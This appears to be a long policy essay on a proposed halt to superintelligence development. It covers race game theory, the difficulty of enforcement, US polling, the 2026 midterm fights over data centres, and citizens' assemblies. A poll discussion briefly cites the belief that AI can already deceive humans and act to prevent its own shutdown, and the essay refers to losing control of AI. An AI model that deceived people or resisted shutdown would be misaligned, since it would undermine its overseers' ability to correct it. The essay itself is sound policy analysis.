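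If the chance of losing control is 10%, a country that races while its rival pauses gets 5 × 0.9 = 4.5, compared with 4 if it also pauses. If its rival races, it gets 2 by racing and 0 by pausing. Each country therefore does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and get 2, although each would have had 4 if both had paused. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and trust will not solve it, because even a country certain that its rival will pause does better by racing.

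Inspections might solve this problem. Suppose a country that secretly races may be discovered early, and that its rival then starts racing too, leaving both with 2. If the risk of losing control is 10% and the chance of discovery is above one in five, cheating on a rival that has paused is worth less than the 4 a country gets when both pause. Inspections can therefore deter cheating even if they are imperfect.

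When the chance of losing control is 20%, racing alone is worth 5 × 0.8 = 4, the same as a mutual pause. Above 20%, a country does better to pause if its rival pauses, but still does better to race if its rival races. This is a stag hunt, a game in which both countries do best by cooperating but neither wants to cooperate alone.

How much trust a country needs depends on the danger. If r is the chance of losing control and p is the chance that the rival pauses, pausing is worth 4p on average, while racing is worth 5(1 − r)p + 2(1 − p). Pausing is better when

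p > 2 / (1 + 5r)

At a 40% risk, a country should pause only if it thinks its rival is more than two-thirds likely to pause too. That threshold rises to 80% at a 30% risk and falls to 50% at a 60% risk.

These results depend on the invented numbers. The game gives each country a payoff of 2 if both race, however dangerous AI is. If each country instead had an even chance of getting a lone racer's payoff, a mutual race at a 40% risk would be worth 1.5 to each, and the trust needed would fall from 67% to 60%.

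A more serious flaw is that a country gets 0 both when its rival overtakes it and when it races alone and loses control of its AI. Most people would consider human extinction much worse than second place. If losing control scored −2, racing alone at a 15% risk would be worth 5 × 0.85 − 2 × 0.15 = 3.95. That is less than 4, so the prisoner's dilemma would become a stag hunt even with the risk below 20%.

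### Catastrophe against defeat

Roussel and colleagues make the cost of catastrophe central to their model of a moratorium. Their team includes Aguirre, whose Future of Life Institute campaigns for one. They consider a single decision by two states, which may be equally capable or have a leader and a laggard. A state that wins by racing has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe, while a state that wins after pausing has none. The model has these values:

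- A safe win is worth 1.
- A safe loss is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. If W is 1, the winner takes everything.
- A catastrophe costs both states C, which can be greater than 1.
- Technological uncertainty, σ, reflects doubt about whether and when anyone can build superintelligence. More uncertainty makes both a lead and a decision to race less decisive.

For equally capable states with W = 1 and σ = 0.1, racing against a rival that has paused raises the chance of winning from 50% to 82%. The paper's formulas then give two thresholds for C, 1.59 and 8.86. Below the first, each state races whatever the other does. Between them, each prefers to do what the other does. Above the second, each pauses even if the other races.

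In the middle range, the worse a catastrophe would be (C), the less a state needs to trust its rival to justify pausing. It should pause if its confidence in its rival is at least 79% when C is 2, 48% when C is 3, and 20% when C is 5. At the same 15% risk, the simple game always leads to a race, mainly because it treats losing control as no worse than losing to a rival.

A smaller prize for winning also favours a pause. If W falls to 0.7, the thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 5.9. Doubling σ to 0.2 lowers them to about 0.8 and 2.2.

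The results change when one state is well ahead. Suppose the leader would win 90% of the time if both states made the same choice, with W again at 1 and σ at 0.1. Once C exceeds 0.97, the leader should pause even if its rival races, because it would still probably win. But the laggard should race until C reaches 3.66. If the United States is far ahead, China may therefore have more reason to cheat than an equal rival would.

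The model's 15% risk has weak support. Roussel and colleagues derive it partly from surveys in which 38% to 51% of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of extremely bad outcomes. Those answers do not amount to an estimate of 15% or isolate the effect of racing. The model also assumes that pausing removes all risk and that one of the states still builds superintelligence, which is closer to slow, perfectly safe development than to the halt in the draft agreement. A pause would be less attractive if it left some danger.

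The paper lists other simplifications in its model. Each state acts as one person with no elections to win, both states agree on how bad a catastrophe would be, and they choose only once, though in reality they could watch each other and respond. The model also leaves out inspections, so it can show that states might want a moratorium but not that they could enforce one.

### Whether the real race is a stag hunt

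In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), Hélène Landemore, a political scientist at Yale, and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, compare AI development to a stag hunt. The hunters can catch a stag only if they all keep to their posts, but each can leave to catch a hare alone. The stag represents a pace of development slow enough to be safe, and the hare represents a temporary lead.

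Landemore and Tang see one race among companies and another among countries. American companies and officials use the race with China as their main argument against binding rules at home, so ending the international race would also remove an excuse for the domestic one. Landemore and Tang think this requires verification and a witness that all sides believe, but not a world government. They would make a global citizens' assembly that witness. Evaluators engaged by the companies and using the companies' own risk thresholds could hardly reassure a rival government.

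This solution works only if governments would prefer a shared slowdown to a lead. A president who puts the chance of losing control of AI at 5%, and considers defeat by China almost as bad as losing control, is in a prisoner's dilemma. Proof that China had stopped would make racing more tempting. Such a president would stop only if they feared being caught and punished, or changed their mind about the risk.

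Roussel and colleagues argue that governments are becoming more worried about AI. They cite the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, in which 28 countries, including the United States and China, raised concerns about catastrophic risks from frontier AI. Several countries then set up AI safety institutes. These steps are weak evidence that governments would accept a halt, because none required a country to give up a more capable model. Scher and colleagues judged in 2025 that neither the American nor the Chinese government was worried enough to stop development, and in June 2026 the White House ruled out mandatory licensing.

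Less is known about China's aims. Wu's roadmap shows what Alibaba wants, but not whether China's leaders would insist on racing if the United States stopped. China signed the Bletchley Declaration, and in 2024 it agreed with the United States that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Neither commitment limits how capable Chinese AI can be, so they reveal little about China's aims for superintelligence.

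Chinese investment in AI does not show whether China would accept a halt. A government that wanted supremacy above all else would invest heavily, but so would one that would gladly stop if it could trust the Americans to stop too, because in both cases racing is the best response to a rival that races. China's answer to a serious offer of a mutual, verified halt would be better evidence of its intentions than anything its companies announce.

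The winner's gain, W, is also uncertain. The China objection assumes that a lead in AI would turn into lasting power. If the second-place country could soon build the same systems, W would be small and a pause would be easier to sustain.

### Cheaper training

Even governments that wanted a halt might lose the ability to enforce it. Estimates collected by Barnett suggest that the computing needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. A model that now takes 10²⁴ operations to train would take fewer than 10²² after a little over four years at the slowest rate, or less than 14 months at the fastest. Under the draft agreement, anyone could then train it legally and without inspection.

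Lowering the limits would mean monitoring smaller clusters, and a single discovery could make any schedule for lowering them too slow. The transformer, the design behind current language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of about seven, equivalent to roughly two years of ordinary progress. The research ban is harsh, but a long halt would probably need something like it.

Developers might also avoid the limits by linking many small clusters. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, start-ups have already trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across continents, using ordinary internet connections. Training a 10-billion-parameter model on a trillion fragments of text would take roughly 6 × 10²² operations, enough to require approval under the draft but well below the forbidden level. Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters or asking internet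 providers to look for suspicious traffic, though a skilled developer might disguise that traffic.

A halt would be even harder to enforce after someone had trained a dangerous model. Companies may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train a frontier model, but a few chips are enough to run it. The largest openly available models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Barnett concludes that nobody can yet prove to a rival government that every copy is gone. Inspectors would therefore have to find even small clusters and check what they were running.

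The draft agreement lets people keep running existing models because, in August 2025, none seemed able to advance AI research much. By September 2026, Amodei was describing AI as increasingly able to build its successors. If he is right, an agreement signed now would need to restrict the use of some existing models as well as the training of new ones.

### Hidden data centres

People who want to control chips disagree about how easily a country could hide a data centre. *We need a hardware moratorium now*, another online proposal, argues for halting the production of AI chips on the grounds that data centres are easy to hide and chip factories are not. Scher and colleagues think satellites would reveal the largest data centres by their size, heat and power lines.

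Large clusters of AI chips are easier to detect by their power use than small ones. An H100 chip uses about 700 watts, so 100,000 of them need at least 70 megawatts, as much as a small city. A cluster of 1,000 needs only about 0.7 megawatts, which would not stand out in an industrial district, but it could perform 10²⁴ operations in 12 days. Inspectors would have to find clusters this small through sales records and informants, and smuggled chips may have left no records.

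A country with no secret AI project may still refuse to let foreign inspectors into its military bases to confirm that, and its rival might then start racing out of suspicion. In the simple game with a 40% risk, a country should race once it thinks the chance that its rival is racing is more than one in three. Barnett draws some hope from the START treaties, under which the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of nuclear sites despite deep distrust.

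A hidden project would be weaker than an open one because it would have fewer chips and could not recruit well-known researchers without someone noticing their absence. The agreement would still be useful despite some cheating if the cheats progressed slowly enough for other countries to find them.

### The surveillance that enforcement needs

To close these gaps, governments would have to watch people as well as machines. Under the draft, officials could question researchers about their work and monitor their jobs. Police could pose as chip dealers to catch illegal buyers. The ban on teaching and publishing some research would restrict speech, and American courts might not allow it. In 1979 the US government tried to stop *The Progressive* magazine from describing how a hydrogen bomb works, but it dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule on such bans.

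Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse these powers, and propose narrow legal authority, international controls and transparency as safeguards. They also argue that doing nothing is more dangerous for freedom, because if a company built superintelligence and kept control of it, between one and ten people might hold unrivalled power. This is a fair reply to someone who expects superintelligence soon, but it is less convincing to someone who thinks it is decades away, because the surveillance would begin now to prevent a tyranny that might never come.

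The safeguards would also protect some people better than others. An American researcher could challenge an intrusive interview in an independent court, while a Chinese researcher would have much less protection. The treaty would give the Chinese government, which already monitors its citizens closely, another reason to monitor them.

Monitoring AI researchers could avoid the need for much wider surveillance later. If researchers kept reducing the computing power needed for training, home computers would eventually be able to train dangerous models. Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could monitor all those computers and consider it morally undesirable to try. They would rather restrict the work of a few thousand specialists than inspect the computers of billions of people.

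Krueger's inference-only chips might reduce the need to watch people, since owners could not use the chips to train models. But whoever approved models for the chips would also decide which ones people could run on them. A government could reject a model because it was dangerous, or because it answered questions about politics too freely.

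## What the public says in polls and elections

A halt that lasted for years would need public support, and the 2025 Statement on Superintelligence made "strong public buy-in" a condition for lifting the ban it calls for. Americans have told pollsters since 2023 that they would like AI to develop more slowly or under tighter control. But they rank AI low among the issues they vote on, so it is hard to tell from an election what they want done about it.

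### The main polls

The most quoted figure comes from a poll that the Future of Life Institute commissioned to accompany its 2025 statement. The polling firm published the results in *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (Bryson Gillette, 2025). The news site Common Dreams reported that the polling firm Data for Progress asked voters in September 2026 about a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. The same month, *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reported on a poll for a new group founded by Alex Bores, a New York legislator who wrote an AI regulation bill and then lost a primary for Congress.

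In 2023, the research group Rethink Priorities asked the public about a pause shortly after an open letter demanded one. Later that year, two of its researchers, Elsey and Moss, ran a survey about the one-sentence statement on extinction published in May. In Britain, YouGov ran a poll for ControlAI.

| Date | Pollster | Sample | What people judged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | Rethink Priorities | US adults | A pause on some kinds of AI development | 51% for, 25% against |
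| June 2023 | Elsey and Moss | 2,407 US adults | The one-sentence statement on extinction | 59% agreed |
| January 2025 | YouGov | 2,344 British adults | Outlawing AI smarter than humans | 60% for |
| September 29 to October 5, 2025 | Bryson Gillette | 2,000 US adults | How developers should proceed with "superhuman AI" | 30% never, 34% only after confirmation that it can be controlled and made safe |
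| September 2026 | Data for Progress | Over 1,300 likely US voters | A temporary pause on advanced AI and a permanent ban on superintelligence | 68% for, 25% against |
| September 2026 | Poll for Bores's group | 1,502 registered US voters | The speed of AI development | Half said too fast |

The 64% that campaigners cite from the 2025 poll combines people who said "never" to superhuman AI with those who would wait for proof of safety. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* reported the two groups separately, and disclosed that the Future of Life Institute gives money to Transformer's publisher. Another 16% wanted companies to develop superhuman AI through normal business processes or as quickly as possible. Opposition to "expert-level AI", which is close to AGI, was somewhat weaker. The institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation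 (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that 17% said never and 40% wanted to wait.

Roussel and colleagues cite a Reuters/Ipsos poll to corroborate the 64%. A Reuters/Ipsos poll in May 2023 found that 61% of Americans thought AI could threaten humanity's future. But someone can believe that and still want companies to build superintelligence, so the result is only indirect evidence of public support for a ban.

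Opinion varies a good deal between countries. In 2025, the Pew Research Center asked people in 25 countries whether the growing use of AI made them more concerned or more excited. Half of Americans were more concerned, compared with a median of 34% across the countries surveyed and only 16% in South Korea. American polls are therefore a poor guide to what people elsewhere would accept. Pew did not survey China, where public opinion would matter a great deal to any international halt.

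### How the question changes the answer

In 2023 the AIMS survey, an academic-style study of attitudes to AI, asked people about the pace of AI development. According to *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey*, 30% called the pace fine, 19% were uncertain and 2.5% thought it too slow, which leaves just under half who thought it too fast. Around the same time, the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, which campaigns for AI safety rules, found that 72% preferred to slow AI down and 8% to speed it up. The gap of more than twenty points is probably due in part to the answer options, since AIMS respondents who were content with the pace could say so directly. Compared with the AIMS figure, the half of voters in the Bores poll suggests that concern has barely changed since 2023, whereas a comparison with the 72% would suggest that it had fallen.

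In 2023, YouGov found 58% to 61% support for a pause, using several wordings. Rethink Priorities found modestly lower support and thought its own "somewhat more neutral framing" might explain the difference. Supporters outnumbered opponents in every version.

The wording matters more for a permanent ban. Only 30% chose "never" in the 2025 poll, where respondents could also choose to wait for proof of safety. A year later, Data for Progress asked people to accept or reject a package that included both a temporary pause and a permanent ban, and 68% supported it. That result doesn't show how many supported the ban by itself. Some people may also have changed their minds between the two polls, especially after the Hugging Face attack.

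People will also support several policies at once. In the 2025 poll, 73% supported "slow, heavily regulated" development and 64% supported an immediate pause until AI was proven safe. At least 37% must have supported both, although a company cannot pause development and continue it slowly at the same time. Public Citizen's *AI Polling Memo* (2026) summarises an Ipsos poll from March 2026 in which 66% agreed that AI development needs to slow down and 76% felt that people need to keep up with it. Those two views are compatible, since a bookkeeper who wants AI to slow down still has to learn to use it.

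All of these sponsors had aims of their own. Before answering, respondents in the 2025 poll read a description of superhuman AI that mentioned "enormous benefits" as well as "extreme risks". They also read that many researchers expect AI to go from expert-level to superhuman quickly, perhaps within weeks. Most people have never had to form a view about superintelligence, so pollsters have to describe it, and this description was fairly balanced. Reading it may still have caused some of the respondents' worry.

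The institute then overstated the results. Max Tegmark, its president at the time of the launch, announced that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence", as Hardin reported. That figure counts everyone except the 5% who wanted development "as quickly as possible", so it includes people with no clear opinion and the roughly 11% who were happy to leave superintelligence to normal business processes. Hardin's press release also described the 64% as wanting to wait for "scientific agreement", which is closer to the institute's statement than to the answer people chose.

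### Do people who know more want more caution?

Bryson Gillette tested respondents on what AI can already do and grouped them by score. Among high scorers, 72% opposed developing superhuman AI or wanted to wait for proof of safety, compared with 49% of low scorers. The low scorers were only 15% of the sample, or about 300 people, but the 23-point gap is too large to be due to chance. The institute concluded that people who know more about AI demand tighter safeguards.

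The test's design partly produces that result. It marked people correct if they said that AI can already deceive humans and act to prevent its own shutdown. Someone who believes both gets a higher score and also has a reason to be cautious.

The poll is weak evidence that better-informed voters would choose a halt. Of those who opposed superhuman AI or wanted to wait, 55% said they knew nothing about AI or had only a basic understanding. Support for unrestricted development was unusually high among people who described themselves as experts or as having advanced knowledge (46%) and among people who work in AI (52%). These groups may understand the technology better, or they may like it because they earn money from it. A better test would give people balanced information and then ask them again.

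### Slowing AI, banning it and voting on it

Someone who says AI is moving too fast might be satisfied with licensing, longer safety tests or a few years' delay. The 34% who would wait for proof of safety want a ban now, but not forever. In these polls, a conditional ban on superintelligence would have majority support, but a permanent one might not.

Pollsters rarely ask people to weigh the costs of a pause. In the 2025 poll, 59% thought competition with other countries was a good reason to develop superhuman AI, while 66% thought possible extinction was a good reason not to. Krueger cites polling in which most Americans, including 70% of Democrats, supported a pause by American companies until Congress acts. This support is more telling than support for a pause in general, because a pause by American companies alone would leave their Chinese rivals free to continue.

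On the separate question of who should decide the future of AI, Gold reports that Democrats and Republicans in the Bores poll agreed it should be the American public, not billionaires in Silicon Valley. Billionaires are easy to reject, and a choice between them and the public leaves out legislators, regulators and scientists. The poll also supported a position Bores had already taken in *'Give the American people a say in how AI develops'* (Gioino, 2026), published a day earlier.

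When Bryson Gillette asked who should determine whether and how to develop advanced AI, people favoured international scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientists. Technology companies came fourth, though low scorers put them first. Many people who want a public decision may therefore be content to let experts and officials make it, and none of these polls shows that they want a referendum.

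Most people do not think much about AI. In 2023 Rethink Priorities estimated that 70% of US adults wanted an agency to regulate AI as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines, but that 72% worried about AI little or not at all in daily life. AI still ranked last of the 13 issues in the Bores poll, months after the Hugging Face attack.

### Data centres in the 2026 midterms

Opposition to data centres, a more local concern than AGI, rose from 42% in December 2025 to 63% the following summer, according to Emerson College Polling's *Opposition to data centers growing* (2026). It was strongest among people with postgraduate degrees, at 79%, and weakest among those with only a high school education, at 37%.

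In April, Port Washington, Wisconsin, voted about two to one to restrict future data centres. *Wisconsin city passes nation’s first anti-data-center referendum* (Katzenberger, 2026) described the vote as the first of its kind. In June, Monterey Park, California, banned data centres by 86% to 14% (CP&DR, *June 2, 2026 Ballot Measure Results*, 2026).

On November 3, opponents of data centres won 40 of 41 local ballot measures. Voters approved 27 measures that restricted data centres or expressed opposition to them, and rejected 13 that would have helped developers, according to Mills (2026) in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a proposal to review data centres and other large developments.

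Democrats won control of Congress the same day and took the governorships of Texas, Ohio, Georgia, Nevada and Iowa from Republicans. The new governors of Texas, Ohio and Georgia had all promised moratoriums on data centre construction, according to Mansoor's *Blue Tsunami’s Clearest Takeaway* (2026). In Texas, Gina Hinojosa defeated Greg Abbott after making a moratorium central to her campaign. Candidates of both parties supported moratoriums. Kelly Ayotte, the Republican governor of New Hampshire, called for one and was re-elected. In Wisconsin, the Democrat David Crowley at first opposed a moratorium, then supported it under pressure from his Republican opponent, according to ABC News' *Data centers took a beating in the midterm elections* (2026). Data Center Watch, a research project, had checked the positions of 34 winning candidates for governor, of whom 32 wanted stronger regulation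 or restrictions and 12 supported bans or moratoriums.

Two Republican senators lost after campaigns in which data centres featured heavily. In Ohio, Sherrod Brown accused Jon Husted of giving away $2.5 billion to out-of-state corporations and billionaires. In South Carolina, Annie Andrews ran advertisements against "Data Center Darline", her name for Senator Darline Graham.

Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans known to have lost by the day after the election were "boosters" on its scorecard of AI policy. But it did not compare them with the Republicans who won, so this does not show that boosters were more likely to lose. If 85% of all House Republicans were boosters, a random group of 15 would include about 13. Newsweek also reported that 60% of the five defeated Republican senators were boosters, but it counted only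 two, or 40%. It may have included Graham, who lacked a booster score but received the most money from AI donors.

### Did voters want a pause on AI itself?

Krueger argues that voters objected to more than power bills and nearby construction, and that the new Congress should pause AI development itself. He founded Evitable, a nonprofit that warns the public about AI, and his proposal for new chips depends on governments wanting such a pause.

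Others who studied the results thought AI mattered less. Brent Buchanan, a Republican pollster, told a Newsweek event that when his firm asked what had driven people's votes, AI was "literally the bottom option", at 1%. The Democratic consultant Larry Huynh said the election was about "costs and corruption". He thought data centres mattered because developers got tax breaks while voters paid more for electricity. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, heard people complain that the world was spinning out of their control, but not about any specific effect of AI. He did not think the country should stop building data centres.

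Exit polls do not necessarily contradict Buchanan. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reported that data centres were a major factor for more than half of voters, but a voter can call them a major factor and still say the cost of living decided her vote. CBS also found that most Republicans opposed a data centre in their area and predominantly voted Republican anyway. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center* (2026) reported that Democrats had a 21-point advantage on the issue among voters in battleground areas, but this came from a sponsored exit poll promoted by the campaign group Climate Power and should not settle the matter either.

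The local measures are the clearest evidence, because people voted on data centres without also choosing a party or candidate. Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, saw little difference between Democrats and Republicans in the places that passed them. But voters in Monterey Park were not asked about training runs, and if a town rejects a data centre, the company can still train the same model elsewhere.

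People's reasons for opposing data centres also count against Krueger's argument. RealClearPolling's *Plurality of Americans Want Data Center Construction Halted* describes a poll in which only 14% named negative views of AI itself as their top concern, while 18% named water and another 18% named energy. In Texas, Clayton Tucker credited his election as agriculture commissioner partly to ranchers who feared for their water supplies.

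Persily took a position between the two, arguing that complaints about bills and water were reasonable but that wider anxiety about AI had affected how people saw data centres. Buchanan's own focus groups fit this view. Participants called data centres "soulless", and some wondered whether they would be used for surveillance. His respondents also put AI companies alongside health insurers and drug companies when he asked which industries Democrats should crack down on.

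Krueger can make a good case from the polls that many Americans would support a pause, but the midterms add little to it because voters gave the winners a much clearer mandate on data centres than on AGI.

### What the AI industry and its critics spent

The AI industry's largest political network, Leading the Future, launched in August 2025 with about $100 million in backing from OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman and prominent technology investors. It works through super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates. According to *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026), its main purpose was to block state AI rules and punish legislators who proposed them. A rival network, Public First, supports AI regulation and received $20 million from Anthropic in February 2026, so the contest was partly between AI companies.

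The two networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, including $21.3 million to support or oppose Bores, according to a summary of Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026) in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). Bores lost to Micah Lasher. The spending may have contributed, but one result cannot show how much. Bores himself said the spending had "really served to elevate the issue of AI".

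Leading the Future was more careful in the general election. By October 26 it had spent only $7.4 million on those races and still had $34 million. Across all the AI super PACs, only 5% of direct spending went to contested general election races. Their biggest general election bet was on Graham in South Carolina, who lost after receiving $4.5 million in AI money. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that most of the Republicans whom AI super PACs supported lost. Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", though it had an obvious interest in that reading. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, also judged that the pro-AI groups had struggled to turn their money into victories.

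Candidates had far more to spend arguing the other side. Campaigns of all sizes spent more than $380 million on television advertisements that mentioned data centres, and Democrats outspent Republicans on these by more than three to one. Many of the advertisements were also about prices or corruption, so the total overstates spending on AI as an issue. It still suggests that an industry with $100 million can lose a public argument, at least once voters are paying attention.

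The AI industry has better odds in primaries, where few people vote. A donor who helps the primary winner in a safe seat usually gains an ally in Congress. Leading the Future supported candidates from both parties. Nick Penniman, whose group Issue One campaigns for political reform, expected AI companies to "play both sides of the aisle as much as possible" to keep regulation weak. Because AI ranks so low among voters' priorities, a legislator could support a moratorium on data centres at home, vote in Washington against licensing frontier models, and lose few votes over it.

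Donors also have a growing reason to hide their spending. Common Dreams' *Voters in Key States See AI Campaign Cash as More Politically Toxic* (2026) reports an October poll in which voters in key states considered AI campaign money more toxic than money from AIPAC, the pro-Israel lobbying group. Leading the Future routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, and a watchdog has alleged that this broke federal disclosure rules. If donors can hide their spending until after the vote, even voters who care about AI cannot hold candidates to account for taking the money.

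## Ways for the public to decide

Polls give only a broad indication of how people would judge a proposal, as Frazier (2026) observed when introducing an interview with Tang in *Citizens' Assemblies in AI Governance*. Their results also aren't binding. A government that wanted the public to settle whether companies may build AGI could leave the choice to the legislature, hold a referendum, or convene a citizens' assembly of randomly selected people. AI companies have also run their own consultations.

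| Method | Who takes part | Who sets the question | What information they get | Whether the result binds anyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vote in a legislature | Elected representatives | Legislators, mainly party leaders and committee chairs | Hearings, staff research and lobbying | Yes, as law within the country |
| Referendum | Every voter who turns out | The government, the legislature or, in some places, citizens who collect enough signatures | The campaign and the news | Depends on the constitution |
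| Citizens' assembly | Tens or hundreds of people chosen by lot | Whoever convenes it | Days or weeks of briefings, with experts to question | Rarely, unless a government commits itself beforehand |
| Company consultation | Users, or a sample the company recruits | The company | Whatever the company provides | No |

Legislators can hear evidence, write a law and amend it if it works badly. But voters choose legislators on dozens of issues at once, and AI ranked low among those issues in 2026. A referendum lets people vote on AI separately from other issues, but it reduces the question to yes or no. The United States has no procedure for a national referendum. The nearest equivalent would be a ballot initiative in California, where voters can pass state laws directly and where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters. A company could respond by training its models in another state, and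 Congress could override the result.

A citizens' assembly gives a few people much more time and help than voters get in a referendum. DemocracyNext, an institute that promotes such assemblies, counts more than 1,000 of them and similar forums worldwide. Its founder, Claudia Chwalisz (2024), describes a French assembly that met from December 2022 to April 2023 to consider end-of-life law. Its 184 members deliberated for 27 days and questioned more than 60 experts. They wrote 67 recommendations, with 92% agreement, and advised France to allow assisted dying and euthanasia under certain conditions. But the rest of France had not heard the evidence and had no particular reason to accept the conclusions.

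### Cambridge, Massachusetts, 1976–77

In 1976 Harvard planned a laboratory in Cambridge for recombinant DNA research, which combines genes from different organisms. Some biologists feared that altered bacteria might escape and cause disease. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, called public hearings, and in July the city council declared a three-month moratorium on the experiments that needed the strictest containment. It later extended the moratorium.

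The city manager chose eight residents to study the matter, including a nun, a doctor, a structural engineer and a former mayor. None of them worked in the field. The group, called the Cambridge Experimentation Review Board, heard testimony for several months. At one session, supporters and opponents of the research argued their cases as if in court and questioned each other. In January 1977 the board unanimously recommended letting the research go ahead under federal guidelines, with extra local safeguards. The council made the recommendations law in February.

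The case is good evidence that people with no training in a science can weigh its risks if they have time and can hear experts disagree. It also shows a workable order: the riskiest experiments stopped first, then the board deliberated, and then the council decided. If companies kept training AI systems while an assembly on AGI met, their actions might settle the question before the assembly reported.

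But the board had a much easier question. It had to decide whether certain experiments were safe enough for Cambridge, not whether genetic engineering should exist, and it could build on existing national guidelines. If it had said no, scientists could have done the same work in another city. The city manager also chose the members, so a different manager could have picked a more timid or more compliant board.

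### Zwentendorf, 1978

Austria had already built its first nuclear power station, at Zwentendorf on the Danube, when the government held a referendum on a law that would let the reactor start. On November 5, 1978, about 50.5% of voters rejected the law, by a margin of some 30,000 votes out of 3.2 million. The reactor never started, and in December parliament banned nuclear power generation unless another referendum approved it.

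Lazar and Pascal fear that the money already invested in AGI will determine what happens to it. Austrian voters rejected the Zwentendorf nuclear plant despite the money already spent on it. Their vote was legally binding, and the plant's owners were mostly public utilities, which could hardly defy the state. Anthropic's spending commitments are far larger than the amount spent on Zwentendorf, and its investors could sue, lobby or move the work abroad.

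The vote was also partly about Chancellor Bruno Kreisky. He supported the plant and had hinted that he might resign if he lost, which gave his opponents a reason to vote no whatever they thought of nuclear power. The margin was so small that these voters may have decided the result. Kreisky stayed on and won a larger majority the next year.

Turnout was 64%, so only about 32% of eligible Austrians voted against the plant, which was enough to stop it. If the result had been reversed, 32% would have been enough to start it, though few people would call that "strong public buy-in". A referendum on lifting a ban on superintelligence could reasonably require more than a bare majority.

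### Landemore and Tang's global assembly

In *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern*, Landemore, Sorota and Tang (2023) proposed that citizens chosen by lot help govern AI through a global assembly alongside local ones. Their model was the Conference on the Future of Europe, which brought together 800 randomly selected Europeans in four panels.

The September 2026 version gives the assembly a more specific purpose, which is to serve as a witness so that rivals can trust one another to slow down. Amodei and Altman had just promised to let embedded evaluators into their companies, but Landemore and Tang doubt that rivals would believe evaluators the companies bring in.

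The assembly would represent humanity's diversity and be independent of both frontier companies and national governments. On *Scaling Laws*, a Lawfare podcast, Landemore (2026) explained the case for selection by lot and argued that elected officials, technical experts and AI companies should not decide AI's purpose and limits by themselves. People chosen by lot don't have shares to protect or elections to win, and nobody can know in advance whom to try to influence.

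Setting a pace can mean speeding up some uses of AI while holding back others. In SayIt's *2026-09-21 BS-TBS Hōdō 1930 Interview Summary* (2026), a record of a Japanese television interview, Tang compares AI tools to vehicles that range from bicycles to rockets. Tang says that translation, which people know to be safe, should keep accelerating, and that compute meant for systems "even further beyond our understanding than rockets" should go to the safe uses instead.

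A citizens' assembly could be drawn by lottery from the whole world. In 2021 the organisers of a Global Assembly on climate picked 100 points on the map at random, weighted towards populated areas. Local groups recruited candidates near each point, and a second draw balanced the members by characteristics such as age and gender. In an assembly of 100 with seats in proportion to population, about 18 members would come from India, 17 from China and 4 from the United States. If humanity were evenly divided on a halt, a random group of that size would usually start with between 40 and 60 members in favour, so a close vote would be weak evidence of what the world thinks.

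Independence from governments would be harder to achieve than independence from companies, because members have to go home afterwards. The US government would have good reason to suspect that Beijing had put pressure on the 17 from China, and the Chinese government might suspect the organisers, their funders or the evaluators. Secret ballots would help, but not if a government could decide which of its citizens could attend.

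An assembly also cannot detect cheating. It could set the risk thresholds, question evaluators in public and judge whether they had been honest and thorough, but would rely on them for the facts. The promises of access that Landemore and Tang describe came from American companies. Unless evaluators could enter Chinese companies too, the assembly could not assure Washington that China had slowed down. The proposal would make inspections more believable, but someone would still have to negotiate them.

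### The faster plan

A month earlier, Landemore, in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, had set out a broader plan in three tiers. Landemore would rather start with assemblies in as many countries as possible, but fears there may not be time. The plan therefore begins with something quicker:

- Chatbots would ask people worldwide what they want AI to do, what it should never do and who should govern it. AI models would combine the answers into a draft "constitution" within months.
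- People would discuss the draft with one another online, with AI facilitators, and correct or replace parts of it.
- Countries would hold citizens' assemblies, with referendums where possible, and a global assembly would ratify, amend or replace the result.

Only the AI companies can reach that many people at once. ChatGPT passed a billion monthly users in June 2026, and Google and Meta report similar numbers. But relying on these companies is hard to reconcile with the independence that Landemore and Tang asked for in September. OpenAI would be distributing the question, and its models might summarise the answers, even though one possible answer is that OpenAI should stop developing AGI.

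The Economist compared 25 frontier models with people in 88 countries who had answered the World Values Survey. Many models' answers reflected more extreme values than the average respondent's, and some were more secular or individualist than those of any society in the survey. Landemore recognises part of this problem and suggests reporting results by region and having several models debate the first draft to create a record of their disagreements. But a few companies would control all the models. Landemore's better safeguard is that human deliberation would eventually replace the first draft, with the United Nations convening the final assembly.

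### Assemblies that have met on AI

The EPFL AI Center's *Citizen's Assembly on AI* describes an assembly of 40 randomly selected people from French-speaking Switzerland. The Federal Statistical Office supplied 7,000 random addresses, and the organisers surveyed 734 residents beforehand. If all the replies came from those addresses, about one person in ten answered, and people who care about AI were probably more likely to answer. The members made 20 proposals, centred on privacy, transparency and meaningful human control. The proposals would regulate how people use AI but don't settle whether anyone should build AGI.

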